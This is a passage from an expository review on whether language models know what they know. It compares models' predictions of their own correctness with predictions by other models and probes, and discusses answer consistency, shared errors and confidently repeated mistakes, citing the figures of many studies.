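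Geiping found that models can learn, with training, to report several internal states that can't be read from the text. One was which "expert" a particular layer had ranked highest for a given word. Experts are small sub-networks, and the models Geiping used send each token to only a few of the many they contain. With 256 experts, a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. The training included a correct answer for every question, whereas Hart's and Koriat's participants never had correct answers about their feelings. The result also doesn't show whether a model reads the state or recomputes it separately.

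### Whether models explain themselves better than others explain them

If a model has privileged access to why it gives its answers, its explanations of them should be more useful than another model's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model would judge from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two respects. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the second model's errors.

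Any sensible explanation might help with such predictions, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped slightly more in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, they removed 35.9% of errors, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. For Gemma 3, they removed 35.0%, compared with 33.2%. The replacements thus provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

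Some of the remaining advantage may come from the models having seen their own written reasoning, which the outsiders had not. This can't explain the Gemma models' advantage, because they don't reason before answering. Similarity could still explain it, because the experiment left out explainers from the same family, which are the most likely to do equally well.

Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations led every predictor to a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Like the shoppers with their stockings, it had given a plausible-sounding reason that didn't match what it would do.

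Barez and colleagues review this literature and conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Most of these tasks concern what a model would do or what state it is in. Privileged access to a model's own correctness is harder to achieve, because correctness also depends on the world, which an outside observer may know better.

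## Whether another model can predict a model's correct answers as well

Suppose that Llama predicts which trivia questions it will answer correctly, and Qwen, a model from a different company, also predicts which ones Llama will answer correctly. If Qwen's predictions are just as accurate, the accuracy of Llama's predictions is no reason to think that it used information about itself. If Llama's are more accurate, it may have used information that Qwen didn't have. The argument for second-order knowledge assumes that a model's self-predictions are about its own knowledge (premise 2). Comparing the two models' predictions is the most direct way to test the rival view that self-predictions are only estimates of how hard the questions are.

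### How to make the comparison fair

Both predictors need the same information about Llama's past results, so they train on the same record, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments. Here the record is a list of questions that shows which ones Llama got right. Either predictor can learn from it, for example, that Llama does badly in chemistry. If Llama still predicts its own results better on new questions, the record can't be the reason.

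*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this the standard test of privileged access. It applied the test to claims about how Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B behave, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, even when the other models were stronger. Neither experiment was about whether a model's answers are correct.

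Testing only one pair of predictions, Llama's and Qwen's predictions of Llama, isn't enough, because Qwen might win simply by being the better predictor. Football leagues deal with a similar problem by having each pair of teams play once at each ground. A strong team may win both matches, but strength can't explain why teams on average do better at home, since every team plays both home and away. With two models and two records there are likewise four scores, and the equivalent of home advantage is

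self-advantage = average score of the models on themselves − average score of the models on each other

A model that predicts all models well raises the average accuracy of self-prediction and the average accuracy of predicting other models by the same amount, and so does a model that is easy for all models to predict. The difference between the two averages therefore reflects only the advantage models have in predicting themselves.

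### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, and looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

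| Which model answered correctly | Average prediction by A | Average prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average prediction was higher for the questions that only it answered correctly than for those that only the other model did. If both had been estimating the same general difficulty, they would have given the higher average to the same set, whichever was easier. The predictions therefore contained something specific to each model. The difference was small, at five to seven percentage points, and neither model's average reached 50% even on the questions that it alone answered correctly.

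This doesn't yet show privileged access, because each model had trained on its own results. A might have learned from its results that it does well on literature, and B that it does well on sport. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the results it trained on, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model on both models' results. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Whose correct answers | Predicted by A | Predicted by B |
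|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| B's | 0.846 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own correct answers better than A did, and predicted A's at least as well as A did. Kadavath and colleagues found this mixed but encouraging, and saw a similar pattern on just the questions where the models differed. The self-advantage is 0.013. One explanation is that B is a slightly better predictor in general, and A's advantage in predicting itself was just enough to make up for it. Another is that there was no real self-advantage, and B did well on one of the two records by chance. Two models are too few to decide between these explanations.

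### Llama and Qwen

*Generalized Correctness Models* did the same with much larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on questions from MMLU. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 questions and tested on about 3,500.

In one version, the predictors saw the answer as well as the question. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.788. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, with 83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it was more likely to have the right answer when Llama gave a wrong one. A teacher marking a pupil's test has the same advantage, which comes from knowing the subject better and doesn't require access to the pupil's mind.

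In the more relevant version, the models made their predictions without seeing the answers. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. The paper presents this tie as evidence that models have little self-knowledge of this kind, but the two figures are weak evidence either way. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so predicting success on every question would have worked about as well as using either model.

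The AUROCs are more informative, because predicting success every time would score only 0.5. On Llama's answers, Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. On Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732. So both models could predict to some extent which questions Llama would get right, and Qwen did so slightly better. But Qwen's lead was larger on its own answers, as we would expect if models were slightly better at predicting their own correctness. The paper tested two smaller pairs of models in the same way, and averaging its scores gives the following.

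| Pair of models | Average AUROC on themselves | Average AUROC on each other | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.005 |

All three differences are positive, and the largest is close to the 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' models. Differences this small could be due to chance in the training or in the choice of test questions. In another comparison, five models with no training in prediction were slightly worse at predicting their own correctness (0.685) than each other's (0.694).

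Any advantage a model has in predicting its own correctness is small compared with the differences between predictors. Qwen3 8B's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, whichever of the two models they were predicting. Qwen3 8B was also the best of the five untrained models at predicting each of the five. Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.587 when predicting its own correctness, while Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.822 when predicting Gemma's. Someone who only wants to know which of a model's answers to trust would therefore gain far more from finding a better predictor than from asking the model itself.

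The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models, with each answer labeled by the model that gave it. They compared it with eight separate copies, each trained on one model's record. The combined predictor was right 2.2 percentage points more often on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It predicted whether Qwen3 8B's answers were correct better than a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on its own record. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight models, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results.

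The combined predictor had eight times as many training examples as each specialist, which could explain part of this gain. It also saw the answers, so it probably learned partly how to judge them. But it was still about two points more accurate than the specialists when the answers were hidden, so other models' results probably help predict which questions the target model will find hard.

### How much the question gives away

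A much smaller model can predict fairly well whether a large language model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting what it is about. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 as many as Llama 3 8B, and could have stored very few of the answers. A classifier given only the encoder's numbers predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

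Another model could predict a model's correct answers because the wording of a question reveals a lot about how likely the model is to get it right. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the topic alone is a useful guide. Yes-or-no questions are easier than open ones because a guess is right half the time. Some questions also have faulty marking schemes. For example, if the official answer to what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in is "physics", a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier can learn that questions of this type are often marked wrong, even when the model's answers are correct.

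To see how much the topic contributed, Seo and colleagues rearranged one set of questions, ParaRel, so that the test questions covered different topics from the training questions. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and that of a probe on Llama's internal states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. Much of the probe's original success had therefore come from recognising topics. But the probe's lead over the encoder roughly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13, so Llama's states also contained useful information that the encoder's didn't.

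Seo and colleagues count this lead as self-awareness, which is too generous. As with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, the states may only describe the question in more detail. They might encode that it is about an obscure fourteenth-century composer, while the encoder captures only that it is about music, and another large model would have that information too. But removing the effect of topic is also too strict in one way, because a person who knows that she is bad at history knows something about herself, even though her history teacher knows it as well.

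A model can pass some tests of whether it knows its limits without using any information about itself. Seo and colleagues give the example of SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with ones like "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which count as unanswerable regardless of who is answering. A model can pass by understanding the question. Similarly, questions about events after a model's training are a convenient source of things it doesn't know, but a probe can learn to spot them by looking for "2025". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure questions about earlier events. It also counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms a classifier that uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords. According to the paper, most studies of probes omit this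 comparison.

A model's internal states contain a good estimate of how difficult a problem is in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on models' states to predict how hard people find maths problems and how often the model itself would solve them. The probes' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for people, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. A model's success rate may be harder to measure precisely, which would lower the second figure. Even so, a probe trained to predict success from a model's states can easily extract an estimate of difficulty for people from them, and may rely on it.

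### Why models are hard to tell apart

A question's difficulty is a good predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly, because models get many of the same questions wrong. The part of a question's difficulty that is common to most models is its shared difficulty. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects is specific to the individual model, which implies that nearly all of the variation at the subject level is shared.

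Models often share their mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. With three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

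Models also make similar errors when there are no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same problem, and the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across four analyses. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. The models may have learned the same misinformation from similar text, or the problems themselves may be misleading.

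*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this similarity can hide privileged access. Suppose Llama and Gemma answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, Llama alone is right on 10, and Gemma alone is right on the other 10. Suppose Gemma can perfectly predict which questions it will get right, and it predicts that Llama will get the same ones right. Its predictions about Llama will be correct for 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.76.

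People also do this, as when someone who wonders whether a friend knows the capital of Peru first checks whether she knows it herself. If Gemma predicted Llama's correct answers this way, it would be relying only on access to its own knowledge. A researcher who saw Gemma's score might mistakenly conclude that Gemma was good at judging difficulty and that no model needs access to its own knowledge to predict Llama.

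Llama could still outperform the other model in this example. If it had equally perfect access to its own knowledge, its AUROC would be 1. But real signals are much weaker, and Llama's advantage would come entirely from the 20 questions on which the models differ. A small advantage on a fifth of the questions is easy to miss in an average over all 100.

### Questions on which the models disagree

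Ashuach and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. The researchers recorded each model's internal states at the end of each question, before it began to answer. They then trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's own states (a self-probe) or another model's (an outside probe).

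Across all the questions, self-probes had no consistent advantage. In a version of the experiment that also included outside probes on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the self-probes for Llama and Qwen 2.5 scored from 0.012 below the best outside probe to 0.002 above it on factual questions. Gemma's self-probes scored about 0.02 above the best outside probe. But Gemma's states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so its lead may only mean that its states are more informative. The test is also somewhat harder for self-probes because each is compared with the best of several outside probes.

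The researchers then kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models being compared had answered correctly. The two models were Llama and Gemma, for example, when the test was whether Llama's states or Gemma's better predicted Llama's correctness. On factual questions, the self-probes now did better in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, and each lead was statistically significant. When the possible outsiders included the larger model, the self-probes still did better in all nine, seven of them significantly.

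Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, but that is a share of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score, so the absolute gain is smaller. Gemma's result on trivia is one of the largest. Its self-probe beat the best outside probe by 0.034 AUROC, or 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and the self-probe about 0.53. Given one disputed question that Gemma got right and one that it got wrong, the self-probe would order them correctly about 53 times out of 100.

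The other results are similar, with leads of 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models. By the same calculation, the outside probes scored between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57. These figures are averages over several layers of each model. Choosing the best layer raises the largest lead to 0.081, but no self-probe scores much above 0.58. So these probes detected some model-specific information about factual questions, but far too little to tell reliably which of two models knows a given fact.

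In maths, averaging over layers gave the self-probes no advantage even on disputed problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, whereas knowing a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. On factual questions, the self-probes' lead was near zero in the early layers, which mostly process the question's wording. It became reliable around the tenth to fifteenth layer, where earlier research has found that models start to retrieve facts, which fits this explanation. There may also have been less to detect in maths because the researchers recorded the models' states before the models wrote out their working, when it may not yet have been settled whether they would make a mistake in a later step.

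### Whether the test is rigged against outsiders

Testing only on the disputed questions may put the outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, Gemma used perfect access to its own knowledge to predict whether Llama would be correct, and it was right 80 times. It would be wrong on all 20 disputed questions, because those are the ones that only one of the two models can answer. Its AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0. If an outside probe has learned to rely on this kind of signal, the signal will mislead it on the disputed questions. A predictor that judged only shared difficulty would score about 0.5, if the questions that only Llama can answer are about as hard as the ones that only Gemma can answer.

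Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and selected the disputed ones only for the test. This leaves the outside probe's disadvantage in place, but training new probes on the disputed questions would have caused the opposite problem. An outside probe could then have learned to reverse Gemma's signal and predict that Llama is right whenever Gemma doesn't know.

They do consider a different objection, that disputed questions are unusual in some way that favours self-probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt all probes equally, but the outside probes lost more. This doesn't answer the worry about the selection, because a signal that points the wrong way would also make the outside probes lose more.

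The selection can't be the whole explanation. If no model's states contained anything specific to that model, an outside probe would have no misleading signal to rely on, and all the probes should do about equally badly. The maths results are a useful check because the researchers selected disputed problems there in the same way, and the self-probes had no lead. On GSM1K, one of the maths sets, the outside probes at their best layers beat the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.09 to 0.145, but these figures are unreliable because each pair had only 142 to 216 disputed problems.

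So the lead on factual questions is evidence that something in the models' states is specific to each model. How much of the lead comes from Llama's states being informative about Llama, and how much from Gemma's being misleading about Llama, is less clear. The lowest-scoring outside probe scored about 0.48, just below chance, so the misleading effect wasn't large. But when the lead is only 0.02 or 0.03, even a small disadvantage for the outside probes could explain much of it.

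A fairer test would use all the questions, because selecting them can make a useful signal misleading. Researchers could train one probe on Gemma's states and another on Gemma's and Llama's states together, then compare how well they predict Llama's correctness. If Llama's states contain information about its correctness that Gemma's don't, the second probe should do better. Researchers would also need to train a probe on Gemma's states and a third model's, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from having a second representation of the question.

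### The stated confidence of twenty models

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* tested what models report, rather than what probes can find in their states. It asked 20 models from seven companies whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. The models had to reply yes or no before trying. The researchers then compared the models in pairs to see whether the more confident one on a question was also the one that got it right.

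This is the self-advantage again in a different form. Write C for a model's confidence on a question (1 for yes, 0 for no) and P for its performance (1 for right, 0 for wrong), with subscripts for models A and B. The covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together, works out as

cov(C_A − C_B, P_A − P_B) = [cov(C_A, P_A) + cov(C_B, P_B)] − [cov(C_A, P_B) + cov(C_B, P_A)]

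The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's. If Claude's confidence predicts both models' results equally well, and so does Gemini's, the brackets cancel and the total is zero.

The paper uses a rank correlation called Kendall's τ instead of the covariance, but the reasoning is the same. τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship, averaged 0.037 on general knowledge questions, 0.025 on olympiad maths and 0.072 on the easier of the two maths benchmarks. Even these small values overstate what models know about particular questions. Suppose a strong model can answer easy and medium questions, a weak one can answer only easy ones, and each replies yes to the questions it can answer. The strong model is more confident and more successful on the medium questions, so τ is positive,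 even though each model needs only a shared sense of difficulty and a rough idea of its own overall ability. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared everywhere except on the easier maths benchmark, where some models had solved the problems before replying.

The models' confidence did predict their own results, but τ was low because it predicted other models' results nearly as well. The researchers checked this by shuffling the questions separately for each model, which kept each model's confidence paired with its own results but broke any connection with the other model's. Shuffling leaves the first bracket unchanged and makes the second zero on average. After shuffling, τ was clearly higher than in the real data, except on the easier maths benchmark.

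On general knowledge, the models seemed to rank questions by difficulty in much the same order, and differed mainly in how easy a question had to be before they replied yes. One common scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. The shared ranking wasn't especially accurate. Its correlation with how hard the questions actually were for the models was 0.59 overall, but only 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models were right, wrong, confident or unconfident. So the models share some misjudgements about which questions are difficult.

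The paper also compared a model's own confidence with the consensus of all the models, using seven combinations of a model and a benchmark. A model's confidence on a question was the share of yes replies it gave when asked about that question 20 times. The consensus predicted the model's results better in six of the seven combinations, and the two were nearly tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the consensus and 0.622 for the model's own confidence. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the values were 0.751 and 0.731.

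This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging the judgements of many models cancels out their individual errors. A crowd can therefore predict better than a model that knows something about itself that the crowd doesn't. The students' predictions in Nelson and colleagues' study were also less accurate than a table of other people's results, but their rankings contained information that the table lacked. The pairwise comparisons are better evidence, because they would have revealed such information if it had been strong enough to affect the replies.

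The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict each model's success from the question and the brief explanation the model gave before replying yes or no. Its features included the explanation's length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted the model's success better than the model's own replies did. In the legal test, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, while the replies of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Gemini's explanations contained useful evidence about its chances that it did not use in its replies.

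However, a model replies yes whether it is 55% or 99% confident, so when both models in a pair reply yes, we can't tell from their replies which was more confident. The signal that Ashuach and colleagues found was so weak that it would rarely turn a yes into a no. It is therefore quite possible that a model's internal states contain a little information about what that model in particular knows, while its replies contain none that anyone can detect.

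### Equal accuracy from different evidence

Even if another model predicted Llama's correct answers as well as Llama did, the two might use different information. Suppose you predict each morning whether you will finish your work by five, and a colleague predicts it too. You go by how tired you feel, and she goes by how many meetings you have. If you are each right 80% of the time, that doesn't show that you were also going by your meetings.

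Your colleague's success shows only that someone can reach your score without access to how you feel. Checking whether you and she make the same mistakes would help show whether you were using something she wasn't. Similarly, suppose Llama gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and Llama and Qwen each flag 20 questions as likely mistakes and are right about 12 of them. Their overall scores are the same whether or not they find the same 12. If they do, they may well be relying on the same cues. If they find different ones, at least one of them has information that the other lacks or doesn't use, and together they could find up to all 20.

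There is some reason to think that trained self-predictions use a different kind of evidence from an outside model's predictions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that on topics unlike those in the training data, a model's confidence mostly followed how consistently it would choose the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. How consistently Llama would choose an answer is a fact about Llama, but where consistent answers are usually correct, an outside model could easily predict Llama's correctness just as well by judging how hard the question is.

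## What a trained prediction reads: answer consistency and past performance

A model that nearly always answers a question correctly must nearly always give the same answer, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Yax and colleagues used this difference to find out what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), the models made each prediction before answering. They couldn't write out any reasoning, so outside arithmetic the questions mostly tested factual recall.

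### Accuracy and consistency

For each question, Yax and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. If there are M options and pᵢ is the probability of option i, then

accuracy = the probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when every option has the same share, so consistency ranges from 0 to 1. Calculating consistency does not require an answer key.

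Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and it puts 95% on Sydney and splits the other 5% evenly between Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. The entropy H is 0.25 and log 4 is 1.39, so the consistency is 1 − 0.25/1.39, or 0.82. The accuracy, which is the probability on Canberra, is only 0.017.

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
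| 1.7% | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

If self-predictions tracked accuracy, they would be high for the model that favours Canberra and close to zero for the one that favours Sydney, but if they tracked consistency, they would be the same for both.

### What the predictions followed

Yax and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights and an output for the prediction to each model, then trained these to match the original model's accuracy on each question. They held out whole topics for testing. Before training, they asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage, and these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the new output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. This comparison also changes how the prediction is obtained, so some of the gain may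 come from reading a number off an added output instead of asking for it in words.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical questions and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. Its predictions correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. Both figures are high because the model was often right when it was consistent. But on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, it predicted that it would probably be right. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that.

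Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen was trained on eight types of arithmetic problem and tested on a ninth, multiplication by a one-digit number. The predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The trained network gave low predictions for some questions that Qwen answered very consistently, so it was detecting wrong answers that Qwen gave consistently.

The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On the academic and medical questions, their predictions' correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, and on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher. The difference depended on how close a test question was to the training questions, and doesn't seem to come from anything special about arithmetic. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every test, including the arithmetic ones, and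 models trained on arithmetic switched to consistency on medical questions. The held-out multiplications look much like the sums in the training set, whereas a question about the eye has little in common with one about surgery. Yax and colleagues also measured the similarity of individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

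The models also learned to follow consistency first. The correlation between their predictions and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed level. On the academic and medical questions, the predictions later matched accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but not for the held-out topics. By then, the models were largely learning how well they did on particular questions.

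Yax and colleagues describe this later learning as a record of past performance, which covers the training questions and others very like them. The arithmetic result is harder to explain this way. If the network had learned only that Qwen gets 45% of easy multiplications right, it would have made the same prediction for every test question. It must have learned something more specific, such as how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. It may also have become better at recognising the correct product, because the training target was the probability that Qwen had put on the right option, and working out which option was right would have helped to predict it. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and there was no easy way to check because the trained networks could no longer answer questions.

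A second version of the experiment took the prediction from the middle of each network. The predictions still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions, so they weren't simply copying the answer probabilities that form in the last layers. On arithmetic, however, accuracy's lead over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The models' ability to spot confident mistakes in arithmetic apparently depended on later layers.

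### Why a sensible estimate would follow consistency

Consistency may look like a poor substitute for accuracy, but a model with no information beyond its own inclinations could hardly do better. Take the earlier formula, P(IK) = Σ π(a) × P(True | a), and suppose that the model trusts each answer exactly as much as it is inclined to give it, so that P(True | a) = π(a). Then

P(IK) = Σ π(a)²

This is another measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. It is 1 when the model always gives the same answer, and with four options it can't go below 0.25, which is also the lowest value that Yax and colleagues found in Qwen's predictions. It is 0.90 for both the model that favours Canberra and the model that favours Sydney. The second model's prediction that it will be right is therefore correct if judged by its own answer probabilities.

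A model would predict a score near zero only if π(Sydney) were high and P(True | Sydney) were low, meaning that it was strongly inclined to give an answer it had reason to think was wrong. Yax and colleagues doubt that this is generally possible. They argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, so its best sign that an answer is correct is how well the answer agrees with those beliefs. They compare this to a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they saw was more closely related to how consistently they would give the same response than to whether it was correct.

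### First person and third person

Yax and colleagues call following answer consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They call following accuracy "third-person" metacognition, because the model learns from its results how well it does on a topic, as an outsider who saw those results could. If these labels are right, they complicate the choice between self-knowledge and an outsider's inference, because the trained models would be using both. The first-person method would be the one that misses confident mistakes.

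The third-person label fits well because, in the earlier experiments with outside observers, another model learned from such a record about as well as the model itself did.

Whether "first-person" is right depends partly on whether outsiders can find out how consistent a model is. Anyone with access to the model can measure this by asking it the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected this way from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question.

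The model's own way of knowing it could still be private. A friend could discover how firmly you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia by asking you on fifty different days, but you can tell without asking yourself fifty times. Song and colleagues' test for introspection is whether an outsider could do as well with no more computation. A prediction takes one run of the model, while an outsider who can see only the model's text needs many, so the prediction could qualify as introspection.

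But the outsider may be able to see more than text. Yax and colleagues measured consistency exactly by running each model once and reading the probabilities of the options. This takes about as much compute as the trained prediction and is more reliable, so on multiple-choice questions the prediction fails Song and colleagues' test against anyone who can see those probabilities. On open questions, which have no fixed list of options, the outsider would usually have to go back to sampling. An outside classifier that needs little compute might also guess from a question's wording how consistently a model will answer it. Yax and colleagues didn't test one, so they haven't shown that the model has an advantage even over an outsider who sees only the question.

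The model may also not be reading its own state at all. The correlation is compatible with the model reading its consistency, but also with estimating it from features of the question. The network that makes the prediction is an altered copy of the original, which has lost the ability to answer and predicts what the original would do. The copy shares nearly all its weights with the original, so it is unusually well placed to make that prediction, but "first-person" is a loose description of one network's prediction about another.

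Consistency may also reflect a habit of choosing a particular option rather than a belief about the answer. Ding's students worked partly with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding separately reordered the options of 48 of these questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever its content. A model that chooses C fifty times in a row may have a settled view about the chemistry, or it may just tend to choose C when it doesn't know. Yax and colleagues kept the options in one order, so their measure doesn't distinguish a settled view from such a habit.

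### Errors that a model would repeat

If self-predictions follow consistency on unfamiliar topics, a model that firmly holds a false belief will predict that it knows the answer. The model that favours Sydney would predict that it knows the capital of Australia as confidently as a model that does know it, because the prediction tracks how settled the answer is, which reflects belief rather than knowledge.

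How much this matters depends on how often models are consistently wrong. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate. In a smaller test of three Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, and Sonnet's consistency better predicted whether it was right. Ding thinks a minority of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, which would exaggerate the error rates.

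Making models bigger doesn't seem to remove errors that they repeat consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question from Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many that were the same in all 15. Reasoning can also make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

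*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why some errors resemble knowledge. A model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct, and may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. Both answers come from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago. When the model names a birthplace for someone it has no information about, it has no such association to use.

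To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the place where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated. A probe on the model's internal states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones. After being trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type. The same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33% of new questions that produce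 them.

The sorting rule accounts for some of this, because it selects errors that rely on the name at least as heavily as a typical correct answer does. But Cheang and colleagues found that these errors also resemble correct answers in ways the rule doesn't use, such as how strongly the model represents the name. Still, 0.69 is clearly better than chance, though well short of reliable, so even here the internal states contained some sign of the error.

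Other researchers have found stronger signs. Tan and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers from errors that were the same in all 15 samples. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, while a method based on how much the samples varied did no better than chance, at 0.36 to 0.54. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, made a stricter comparison on questions about company accounts, using only answers that a model repeated in all eight further samples. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of these were wrong. Probes separated them from the correct ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The best measure based on the model's output, such as P(True) or the probability of its words, reached 0.55 to 0.62.

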